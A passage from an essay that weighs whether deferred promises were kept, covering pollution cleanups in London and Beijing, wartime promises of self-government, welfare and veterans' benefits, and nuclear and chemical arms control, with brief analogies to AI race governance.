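Income probably mattered, because richer households could afford gas fires and a richer state could subsidise them. By a rough conversion, Britain in the mid-1950s and China in 2013 both had incomes of about $6,000 per person in 1985 prices, within the range where Grossman and Krueger found most turning points.

But income doesn't explain why the governments acted when they did. Beijing had already cleaned its air for the 2008 Olympics by closing factories and restricting traffic, and most of the improvement faded within about a year. Late starters can also act at lower incomes, because other countries have developed the technology. Stern cites research from 2003 that found that China was adopting European emission standards for cars eight to ten years after Europe, although its income lagged Europe's by much more than that.

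Smoke had been killing people in both countries for generations, but deaths alone did not lead to a cleanup. The smogs of 1952 and 2013 drew attention to a harm that people had been treating as ordinary. In Britain, the press and Parliament turned that attention into a law. China's rulers faced no election, but they feared unrest and seem to have taken public anger seriously, even while suppressing it. *Under the Dome*, a 2015 documentary about smog, had well over a hundred million views within days before censors removed it. Politicians in London and Beijing and their families also breathed the polluted air, which may have made them quicker to clean it than to deal with pollution elsewhere.

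Both countries already had laws against pollution, so enforcement and money made much of the difference. China began central inspections of local governments in 2015. By August 2026 inspectors had covered every mainland province three times and handled more than 380,000 public complaints, according to the environment minister, quoted in Beijing Youth Daily's *生态环境部：全国PM2.5平均浓度同比下降6.2%* (2026).

Growing first had benefits for China, where life expectancy rose by roughly ten years between 1980 and 2013 even as the air got worse. Growth paid for food, housing and medicine, and stopping it would have caused deaths too. But cleaning up did not stop growth, since China cut its sulfur dioxide emissions by more than half between 2013 and 2017 while its economy grew by about 7 per cent a year. It might not have managed this in 1985, when it was much poorer, but it could probably have started well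 before 2013.

### When cleaning up late is too late

Smoke and fine particles stay in the air for days or weeks. If a city stops producing them, wind and rain remove what is left. A government that cleans up its air thirty years later than it promised can still give the next generation air as clean as if it had acted on time.

Carbon dioxide, unlike smoke, accumulates in the atmosphere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, estimated in 2013 that 15 to 40 per cent of the carbon dioxide people emit this century will remain there for more than a thousand years. Suppose two countries each emit 100 units of smoke and 100 of carbon dioxide a year, and one stops after ten years and the other after thirty. Each has clean air within weeks of stopping. But the second country has emitted 3,000 units of carbon dioxide and the first only 1,000, and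 much of the extra 2,000 will still be in the atmosphere after everyone involved in the decision has died. To undo this, the second country would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air, which is possible but very expensive at present. China's war on pollution did not reverse this harm, and the country's annual carbon dioxide emissions were about a fifth higher in 2024 than in 2013.

Contaminated soil also recovers slowly, around ordinary factories as well as weapons plants. In 2014 the Chinese government published a national survey in which 19 per cent of farmland samples exceeded its pollution limits. The most common contaminant was cadmium, a toxic metal that rice absorbs and that does not break down. In 2016 the government promised that about 90 per cent of polluted farmland would be in "safe use" by 2020. Officials could meet that target without removing the metal, by changing crops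 or taking fields out of food production.

According to Stern, the economist Kenneth Arrow and colleagues objected in 1995 that advice to grow first assumes environmental damage will not become severe enough to reduce later income. If the damage does become that severe, the country may lose some of the wealth it was counting on to pay for the clean-up.

Keeping the promise late therefore has different results for different kinds of pollution. With smoke, one generation suffered and later generations got the clean air the government had promised. With carbon dioxide and cadmium, a country can stop polluting late and still leave later generations with most of the damage, so the promise is at best partly kept. Even with smoke, cleaning up late doesn't help the people who have already died. The Clean Air Act came 35 years after the 1921 committee, too late for the Londoners who had died less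 than four years earlier in the smog of 1952.

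## Did governments keep the promises they made for after a war?

Wartime promises are easier to judge than the delays in cleaning the air in London and Beijing, where for most of the years that people breathed smoke, nobody had given them a date for clean air. A government that needs soldiers, taxes or calm often says publicly what it will do after the war and for whom. Some wartime hopes, such as joint international control of the atomic bomb, never became promises that anyone could hold a government to. But governments did put their terms in writing on self-government, welfare and veterans' benefits.

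### Irish Home Rule

Home Rule meant a parliament in Dublin that would run Ireland's domestic affairs within the United Kingdom. The Irish Parliamentary Party won 73 seats in December 1910 and held the balance of power at Westminster. According to Dáil 100's *The 1918 General Election*, the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, agreed to Home Rule in exchange for the party's support. Unionists in Ulster, most of them Protestants, raised a private army to resist Home Rule.

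Irish Home Rule became law on 18 September 1914, six weeks into the First World War, but the *Suspensory Act, 1914* suspended it the same day for twelve months. If the war was still going on by then, ministers could extend the delay, but not beyond the end of the war.

The opposition wanted to leave the bill unfinished until the war ended. Asquith told MPs, according to Hansard (1914), the official record of debates, that Irish people at home and abroad would then have had to give up a certainty for a long and uncertain wait. In the same speech he promised the opposition that Parliament would have a chance to amend Home Rule before it took effect, and that the government would never use force against Ulster. The Conservative leader, Andrew Bonar Law, pointed out that Asquith was breaking an earlier promise to settle the amendments before Home Rule became law, and asked whether the new pledge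 was "stronger than the one he gave us before".

The government had therefore made promises to two groups, and it could hardly keep both sets. Both groups sent men to the war, in which about 200,000 Irishmen fought, according to 1914-1918-online.

Ministers postponed Home Rule eleven times. They made the last order, printed in The Gazette (1920), 21 months after the armistice. By then the party that had accepted the wait was almost gone. It lost its leverage over the government in May 1915, when Asquith brought the Conservatives into a coalition. Republicans rose in Dublin at Easter 1916, and the British executed the leaders. That summer ministers tried to start Home Rule early, without six Ulster counties, but the deal failed over whether the exclusion would be permanent. The Irish Story's *Today in Irish History, December 14, 1918* attributes the party's final collapse to the government's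 attempt to conscript Irishmen in 1918. Centenaries Timeline's *General Election* records that the party won six seats in that December's election, while Sinn Féin, which wanted a republic, won 73.

In April 1919 an MP asked whether Home Rule would start as soon as peace was declared. Bonar Law, now a senior minister, answered that it would be a mistake to think so (Hansard, 1919). In November he told the Commons that the Act would come into force with the last peace treaty unless Parliament passed another law first (Hansard, 1919). A month later the prime minister, David Lloyd George, explained that Parliament would pass another law because the Act's financial terms no longer worked and Asquith had given an undertaking about Ulster. He added that no section of Irish opinion wanted the Act any longer (Hansard, 1919).

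Parliament repealed the Irish Home Rule Act of 1914 in December 1920, through the *Government of Ireland Act 1920*. Eight months later, an order published in The Edinburgh Gazette (1921) set the legal end of the war. Whether the government broke its promise depends on whether the war ended when the fighting stopped or on that legal date.

| Date taken as the end of the war | State of the Home Rule Act | Verdict |
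|---|---|---|
| 11 November 1918, armistice with Germany | Suspended | Broken |
| 10 January 1920, peace treaty with Germany takes effect | Suspended | Broken |
| 31 August 1921, legal end of the war | Repealed eight months earlier | Dropped before it fell due |

"Broken" is the fairer verdict, because a soldier coming home from France would have thought the war was over. The law did have some effect, since the 1914 suspension obliged the government to return to the Irish question, as Connell notes in *100 Years Ago*. But the same Parliament that had made the promise could repeal it.

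Lloyd George was right that few people in Ireland still wanted the 1914 Act, but the long suspension had helped discredit both the Act and the party that had accepted it. He also admitted that money had not made up for the delay. He said Britain had spent many millions on Irish land, housing and railways, and that Ireland was more prosperous than ever but also more alienated.

The 1920 Act created two Irish parliaments, but it worked only in Northern Ireland, where unionists had armed themselves against Home Rule. According to Quill Project's *Government of Ireland Act 1920*, only 4 of the 128 members took part in the southern parliament. After a guerrilla war in which more than 2,000 people died, most of Ireland became a self-governing dominion in 1922, with more freedom than the 1914 Act had offered.

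Parliament had used the same statute to postpone a second reform, the Welsh Church Act of 1914, which ended the Church of England's official status in Wales and took away part of its property. The Act came into effect on 31 March 1920, before the legal end of the war, and the Treasury contributed £1 million to reduce the church's loss. The same government had promised both reforms, and both were tied to the end of the war. Churchmen had bitterly opposed the Welsh reform, but no one had raised an army to stop it, and Asquith had not promised its opponents an amending bill.

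### Philippine independence

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and then defeated the Filipinos who were fighting for a republic of their own. In 1916 Congress promised independence "as soon as a stable government can be established". *The Philippine Independence Missions to the United States (1919-1934)* (Bernardita Reyes Churchill, 1981) recounts that Filipino leaders did not press for independence during the First World War, as a gesture of loyalty. When the war ended, they thought they had met the condition. Manuel Quezon, president of the Philippine Senate, told the Americans so in a speech printed as *Manuel Quezon calls for Filipino Independence (1919)*.

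The Americans decided what counted as stable. Filipino politicians sent missions to Washington almost every year from 1919 to 1933. President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to grant independence in December 1920, as the New Zealand Herald's *Mr. Wilson and Congress* (1920) reported, but his party had just lost the election and Congress did nothing. Churchill found that some Filipino leaders seemed to back away from independence whenever it came close, and officials in Washington thought much of the campaign was insincere.

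During the Depression, some Americans came to want Philippine independence out of self-interest. Country Studies' *The Commonwealth* lists sugar-beet, tobacco and dairy farmers, who feared cheap Philippine imports, and West Coast unions, which wanted to keep Filipino workers out. In March 1934 Congress passed the Tydings-McDuffie Act, which replaced the vague condition with a date. U.S. Code's *Recognition of Philippine independence* required the president to give up sovereignty on the first 4 July after a new Philippine government had been in office for ten years. That government took office in November 1935, so independence was due on 4 July 1946. The Act also cut Filipino immigration to 50 people a year almost at once, and Immigration History's *Tydings-McDuffie Act of 1934* describes it as completing the racial exclusion of Asians.

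Japan invaded the Philippines in December 1941, during the wait for independence, and occupied the islands until 1945. Perhaps a million Filipinos died, and the fighting left Manila in ruins. The United States could easily have asked for more time. Instead, Congress passed a law in 1944 that allowed independence to come early. Nobody used it, and President Harry Truman proclaimed independence on the scheduled date.

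The United States therefore kept its 1934 promise on time but its 1916 promise late, by 27 years if Filipinos could reasonably have claimed independence in 1919. Independence also came with conditions. A 1946 trade law tied the peso to the dollar and required the Philippines to give American citizens equal rights to exploit its natural resources. Congress made $620 million in war-damage payments depend on Philippine acceptance of the law, according to Country Studies. In a statement kept by the Truman Library (1946), Truman called it unfortunate that Congress had held back every payment above $500 until the two governments signed a trade agreement.

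Statutes promised Home Rule to Ireland and independence to the Philippines, and a legislature could have repealed either one. But Congress set a date for Philippine independence, while Parliament tied Home Rule to the end of the war, which ministers could define. Some Muslim leaders in the southern Philippines asked to stay under American rule, much as Ulster's unionists wanted to stay under British rule, but Congress had promised them nothing. Philippine independence also suited powerful groups in the United States, whereas by 1919 Home Rule suited hardly anyone in the British coalition.

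### The Cripps offer to India

In August 1917, during a world war in which over a million Indians served overseas, Britain announced that it aimed to introduce self-government in India gradually. It kept this promise at best in part. Reforms in 1919 gave elected Indian ministers limited powers in the provinces, but that year the government also extended wartime detention without trial, and troops at Amritsar fired on an unarmed crowd, killing at least 379 people by the official count.

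Indian politicians therefore had reason to be wary in March 1942, when Stafford Cripps, a member of Winston Churchill's war cabinet, arrived in Delhi with a new offer. Japan had just captured Singapore and Rangoon, and Britain needed Indian cooperation. Under the offer's terms, Indians would elect a body after the war to write a constitution for a self-governing dominion, which could leave the Commonwealth if it chose. Any province could stay out of the new state. Britain would keep control of defence until the constitution was written.

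The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, wanted real power immediately and rejected the offer. The independence leader Mohandas Gandhi is said to have called it a post-dated cheque. In August the party demanded that the British leave at once. The authorities jailed its leaders, arrested more than 100,000 people and, by their own figures, killed over 1,000.

In June 1945 the British government said that its 1942 offer still stood. Labour won the general election the next month. Indian provinces voted in the winter of 1945–46, and a constituent assembly met that December. India became independent on 15 August 1947, exactly two years after Japan announced its surrender. Cripps had promised to begin the process straight after the war but set no date for finishing it, so Britain kept the promise on time. But the British left in a hurry and divided the country. At least several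 hundred thousand people died in the violence, and more than ten million fled their homes.

The Irish Party accepted a deferred commitment, helped to recruit soldiers and got nothing, while the Indian National Congress refused one, went to jail and got roughly what the offer had described. These cases don't show that refusal works better, because Britain's position had changed so much. Britain had won the war but was exhausted. It owed India more than £1 billion for wartime supplies, Indian sailors mutinied in February 1946, and ministers doubted that they could hold India by force. Fearon's model explains why a promiser might break its word after growing stronger, whereas Britain had grown weaker.

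A change of government also helped. Churchill said in November 1942 that he had not become prime minister to preside over the end of the British Empire, and he might have found reasons to delay had he stayed in office. Still, because of its refusal, the Congress party came out of the war with its support intact, whereas the Irish Party had lost its voters by supporting the war while Home Rule never came.

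### Homes fit for heroes and the National Health Service

Within two weeks of the 1918 armistice, Lloyd George told an audience in Wolverhampton that the country's task was to make Britain "a fit country for heroes to live in". The phrase soon became "homes fit for heroes". His coalition won the December election, and Christopher Addison, the minister responsible for housing, promised 500,000 houses in three years. Under his Housing Act of July 1919, councils would build most of them and the Treasury would cover nearly all their losses.

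Builders and materials were scarce, and the cost of a council house rose from around £250 before the war to more than £900 in 1920. Then the economy slumped. Lord Rothermere, a press owner, founded the Anti-Waste League to campaign against public spending, and its candidates won by-elections in 1921. Lloyd George moved Addison out of the ministry that spring, and in July the cabinet stopped approving new houses. The spending cuts of 1922, known as the Geddes Axe after the businessman who recommended them, confirmed that the programme was over. Councils and subsidised private builders eventually finished about 214,000 houses, or 43 per cent of the target.

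The government partly kept its promise. The houses were unusually good, often with three bedrooms and a garden, but many poorer veterans could not afford the rent. In *Homes Fit for Heroes* (1981), the historian Mark Swenarton argued that ministers had treated the programme as insurance against revolution. Soldiers had mutinied over slow demobilisation in January 1919, and strikes were spreading. By the summer of 1921 some two million people were out of work, the unions were in retreat, and the programme no longer seemed worth the money. This is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the rich pay only while the poor can threaten them. The sharp rise in costs gave ministers another reason to stop, so the fading threat of revolution may not fully explain the decision.

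Churchill's government was more careful about making promises during the Second World War. In December 1942 William Beveridge, an economist and former civil servant, published an official report proposing social insurance for everyone, family allowances and a comprehensive health service. The public bought more than 600,000 copies of the report and its summary. Churchill warned his colleagues against raising false hopes and wanted to leave legislation and spending to a government elected after the war. In February 1943 more than a hundred MPs, most of them Labour, voted against the government to demand a firmer commitment. In 1944 the coalition published a plan for a free health service but did not pass a law to create one.

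Labour promised the health service in its 1945 election campaign and won a large majority. Aneurin Bevan, the health minister, got his bill through Parliament in 1946 despite Conservative votes against it. In February 1948, doctors voted by nearly nine to one against the Act. Bevan won enough of them over by letting hospital consultants keep their private patients and by ruling out a full-time salaried service for family doctors. The National Health Service (NHS) opened on 5 July 1948.

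Labour kept its promise on health on time, within one parliament, and partly kept its promise of social insurance. Pensions started in 1946 at rates too low to live on, so many old people had to apply for means-tested help, which Beveridge had hoped to make rare.

The NHS did better than Addison's housing programme, and the difference in who each government depended on helps explain why. Most of Lloyd George's MPs were Conservatives, many of whom had never cared much for Addison's programme, while Labour's own supporters stood to gain most from the NHS. Money doesn't explain the difference, since Britain's public debt in 1946 was more than twice its yearly output, a heavier burden than in 1919, and the country was living partly on an American loan. Nor does the vote by itself, since most of the men who came home in 1918 could vote, and in 1921 voters angry about taxes frightened the government.

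Addison's housing programme was also easier for a government to withdraw than the NHS. The cabinet could stop it by approving no more houses, and the families who would have moved in did not know they had lost a home. The NHS covered everybody from its first day, and within about a year almost the whole population had registered with a doctor. When money ran short in 1951, the government introduced charges for glasses and false teeth but left the rest of the service alone.

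### The GI Bill and the soldiers it left out

After the First World War, Congress promised veterans a bonus but made most of it payable only in 1945. In 1932, during the Depression, about 20,000 of them marched to Washington to ask for the money early, and the army drove them out with tear gas. Congress paid the bonus in 1936, over President Franklin Roosevelt's veto. Politicians wanted to avoid a similar conflict with the 16 million Americans who served in the Second World War.

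Roosevelt signed the GI Bill on 22 June 1944, more than a year before victory. The American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation, had drafted much of the bill and lobbied hard for it. The law offered veterans up to $500 a year for tuition, a monthly living allowance while they studied, $20 a week for up to a year of unemployment, and government guarantees for home, farm and business loans. Each soldier became eligible on leaving the forces. About 7.8 million veterans used the education and training benefits, 2.2 million of them at college.

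The government kept the promise on time for most white veterans. The wording did not mention race, but John Rankin, a segregationist congressman from Mississippi who chaired the House committee on veterans, had insisted on leaving much of the administration to states and local offices. Banks decided who got a loan, and many refused to lend to Black applicants or in Black neighbourhoods. The political scientist Ira Katznelson, in *When Affirmative Action Was White* (2005), cites a 1947 survey of Mississippi which found that two of 3,229 guaranteed loans to veterans had gone to Black borrowers.

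The record on education is more mixed. In *Soldiers to Citizens* (2005), Suzanne Mettler reported that 49 per cent of non-white veterans had used the education and training benefits by 1950, compared with 43 per cent of white veterans. In *Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide* (2003), Sarah Turner and John Bound found that the GI Bill and military service substantially raised the college attainment of Black men born outside the South, much as they did for white men, but that Black men born in the South gained little. White colleges there would not admit them, and the colleges that would admit them turned away thousands for lack of space. The government kept its promise to Black veterans in part, and least of all in the South, where only about 3 per cent of Black adults had been registered to vote in 1940.

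Filipino soldiers fared worse. In July 1941 Roosevelt called the Philippine Commonwealth's army into US service. About 250,000 Filipinos served in it or in guerrilla units that the Americans recognised. The Veterans Administration at first considered them eligible for benefits, which it estimated could cost about $3 billion.

The Rescission Act of February 1946 declared that service in the Philippine army did not count as active service in the American forces for most veterans' benefits. Congress instead gave that army $200 million and kept only payments for service-related disability and death, at half the American rate. Carl Hayden, who managed the measure in the Senate, argued that Congress had never meant the GI Bill to cover the Philippine army. Truman signed the Act but said that the United States had a moral obligation to look after the Filipino veterans.

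Hayden's argument about the original intention had some merit, since Congress had hardly discussed Filipinos in 1944. But the men had served under American command on terms that seemed to include them, and Congress broke the promise when it removed the benefits after they had fought.

Less than five months later, the United States granted the Philippines independence on the date it had promised. Independence cost American taxpayers little, and farmers and unions had lobbied for it. Full benefits for Filipino veterans would have cost billions, and those veterans were about to become foreigners. The Philippines had one representative in Congress, who could speak but not vote, while American veterans had millions of votes in elections and the American Legion to lobby for them.

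The Filipino veterans kept campaigning, and a 1990 law allowed many of them to become American citizens. Citizenship gave them votes, and they had an ally in Daniel Inouye, a senator from Hawaii who had lost an arm in the same war. In February 2009, when Inouye chaired the committee that controlled spending, Congress included $198 million for them in its economic stimulus law. Veterans who were American citizens could claim $15,000 and the others $9,000, and anyone who accepted gave up most further claims arising from that service. Adjusted for inflation, $15,000 in 2009 was equivalent to about $1,400 in 1946, when the GI Bill paid a single student up to about $1,100 for one academic year. The government approved nearly 19,000 claims and rejected more than 20,000, often because it could find no record of the applicant's service. Most of the 250,000 veterans had died by 2009, and their widows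 could not apply in their place.

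## Were nuclear and chemical weapons brought under control after the race to build them?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb with British and Canadian help during the Second World War, began as a race against Germany. Many of its scientists put off asking how the bomb should be used until they had finished building it, and some meant to wait until the war was over.

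### When the German threat ended

James Franck, a physicist who had left Nazi Germany, chaired a committee of Manhattan Project scientists at the University of Chicago. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called fear of a German bomb the "main motivation" for American scientists' work on the weapon. In November 1944, well before the American bomb was ready, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project had hardly got past early research.

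The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat decided he no longer had any reason to be at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Biographers usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. In *Rotblat Account*, he also recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing some forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words.

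Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and that the debate about using the bomb should start only after the test. Others planned to wait until peace returned, because they believed a quick end to the war with Japan would save American lives. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these groups together were still a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide.

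Those who waited for the test on 16 July 1945 left themselves almost no time, because an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a government advisory group called the Interim Committee had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

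Franck's committee objected ten days later. Its members thought secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, since other countries' physicists already knew the basic science. They argued that if the United States used the bomb without warning, nobody would trust a later American proposal to abolish it. They suggested demonstrating it to representatives of the Allied nations in a desert or on a barren island. Even if an agreement was hopeless, they added, a country that wanted to stay ahead should reveal the bomb as late as possible, because an arms race would start the next morning.

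Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the project, went further. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers wrote that Germany's defeat had averted the danger that had justified the work. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed peace terms and Japan had refused them. They also held that the American lead brought an "obligation of restraint". Szilard thought a lead created this duty at once, whereas in the win-first argument it gives its holder the means to be careful later. According to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before Hiroshima.

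The US government had never agreed to stop building the bomb if Germany dropped out of the race, so it broke no promise by continuing. It was still at war with Japan and expected heavy losses in an invasion. But scientists who had joined because of Germany were now working for a different purpose, and they had no say in the change.

### The American offer to give up the bomb

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that the world urgently needed international control of atomic energy. The next month the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. In January 1946 the General Assembly asked the commission for proposals to remove atomic weapons from national armaments.

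The State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, contained the most detailed American plan. Its main scientific author was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants assumed inspection alone would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still operate power stations and do peaceful research under licence from the Authority.

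This would have made cheating easier to spot. Inspectors at a national uranium plant have to work out whether its owners are secretly diverting material, but if only the authority may run such plants, any other plant is a violation. The consultants also wanted the authority to spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. They were trying to solve the commitment problem by making it safe to join even if other members later broke their word.

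Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the UN commission on 14 June that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate system of control, with punishments for violators, was working effectively. He added that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

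Baruch kept most of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan but made it tougher. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch demanded swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He also left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

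### Which should come first, inspection or disarmament?

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the authority and survey uranium supplies | Ban atomic weapons |
| When the United States destroys its bombs | After controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
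| When inspection starts | Before disarmament | After the ban |
| Who punishes violators | The United Nations, without a veto | Each country, under its own laws |

Either sequence would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, foreign surveyors would have mapped Soviet uranium while the United States still had its bombs and the factories to make more. If the Americans then pulled out, they would have kept their bombs and known where the Soviet uranium was. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anybody could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Companies that propose pacing in AI also have to settle who moves first and who checks compliance.

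The Americans had further reasons for refusing to disarm first. They were sending their soldiers home from Europe, where the Soviet army remained, and they relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet advantage in troops. According to the Department of Energy's history, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that the Soviets would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs.

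The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. Most members of the United Nations sided with the United States, so giving up the veto would have meant letting a hostile majority decide on punishments. The United States also exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. But Joseph Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before anyone had made him an offer. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from the autumn of 1946 in which he approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals. The concession answered American criticism that Moscow opposed any checks, and it need not mean that he expected or wanted an agreement. Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb project and knew that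 Truman would not give up his weapons either.

On 31 December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could go no further. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail, and that by then the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

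The United States was never bound to disarm, because its rival refused the offer it had made. The offer also depended on "adequate" control, which the United States would largely have judged for itself, much as it had judged whether the Philippines had a stable government. If the offer counts as a deferred commitment, the closest verdict is that it was dropped before it came due.

The American nuclear monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck's committee had guessed that rivals would need three or four years. The United States had used its lead to make a serious proposal for sharing control, which gives premise 4 some support. But it kept building bombs throughout the negotiations. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

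### The promise in Article VI

Aschenbrenner had the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 in mind when he praised the nuclear precedent. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members give up the right to nuclear weapons, accept inspection and may receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. In return, Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

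In 1963 President John Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit. But the treaty is weaker evidence for winning the race first than Aschenbrenner suggested. The United States drafted it jointly with the Soviet Union, 19 years after losing its nuclear monopoly, rather than imposing it from a commanding lead. They worked together because both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

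Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty identifies who promised to pursue disarmament negotiations and who can hold them to it, but it specifies no event or date that would require them to act. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons pushed for an article on it, and the superpowers agreed to one that named no specific measures and set no deadline. The non-nuclear members' duty not to acquire nuclear weapons began as soon as they joined, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they comply, but no inspectorate checks whether the nuclear powers are negotiating.

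The claimants could once press for more because the treaty would expire after 25 years unless its members extended it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. In return, the nuclear powers offered a set of principles that called for a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Negotiators finished that treaty on schedule, but it has never come into force because it lacks the required ratification from several countries, including China, Russia and the United States.

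Going to court has not helped either. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that Article VI requires countries to conclude disarmament negotiations, not just hold them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sued the nuclear-armed states in 2014. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the court dismissed the cases against them without deciding whether anyone had negotiated in good faith. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss it.

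### Fewer warheads, but no disarmament

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 12,187 were left in January 2026, a fall of about 83 per cent. Most of the cuts followed agreements between Washington and Moscow. A 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and each side's inspectors watched the other destroy them. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range weapons. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal completely.

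By these figures, the superpowers partly kept their promise. Article VI required negotiations, which they held for decades, and tens of thousands of weapons are gone. But 58 years after the treaty, none of the five nuclear powers it recognises has given up its arsenal, and the remaining warheads could still destroy any country. Kimball (2026), director of the Arms Control Association, writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

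The size of the cuts is also weak evidence of how much the nuclear powers were willing to give up. Each superpower still kept thousands of warheads, and the end of the Cold War made the surplus look wasteful. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any surprise attack, while the value of AI has no obvious plateau. If extending a lead in AI always brings more advantage, accepting limits would require the leader to give up something it wanted.

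Ukraine's experience gives leaders another reason to be reluctant to disarm. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept the launch codes. It sent them to Russia in exchange for compensation and a 1994 pledge by Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Nobody can show that Ukraine could have kept or used the weapons, but leaders elsewhere are likely to notice that the pledge did not protect it after it disarmed.

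The decline is nearly over. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 9,745 of the remaining warheads are in military stockpiles and available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. About 4,012 are deployed with operational forces, and just over half of these are on high alert, according to SIPRI, the Swedish peace research institute that publishes their estimates. SIPRI adds that the world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, and that new warheads may soon outnumber the dismantled ones.

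New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia offered to observe the limits for one more year, but BASIC, a British research group, describes the offer as at best a temporary measure. According to Kimball, in June 2026 the two largest arsenals were under no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and no nuclear-armed states were negotiating to limit or reduce their forces.

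Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft to the members because he could see that they would not all accept it. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

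Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) finds wider divisions. Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, but this time several countries were ready to do so, and the nuclear powers disagreed with one another.

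Even without the quarrel over Iran, the conference would have achieved little on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that drafters seeking consensus dropped mention of a successor to New START, criticism of growing arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The final draft set no dates. Kimball blames the five nuclear powers, which he says removed every passage that would have committed them to begin negotiations. The members will next review the treaty in 2031.

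### Chemical weapons had a deadline

Governments did much better with chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 came into force on 29 April 1997 and bans the weapons for every member, with no group of countries allowed to keep them. It also avoided the dispute that had defeated the Baruch and Gromyko proposals, because inspection and disarmament went ahead together. Each country had to declare its stocks within 30 days of joining and start destroying them within two years. It had to finish within ten years of the convention coming into force, meeting targets along the way. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the work.

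| | Article VI of the NPT | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Negotiate towards disarmament | Destroy all chemical weapons |
| Deadline | None | 2007, or 2012 with an extension |
| Who checks | Nobody | OPCW inspectors |
| Result | 12,187 warheads left in January 2026 | All declared stocks destroyed by July 2023 |

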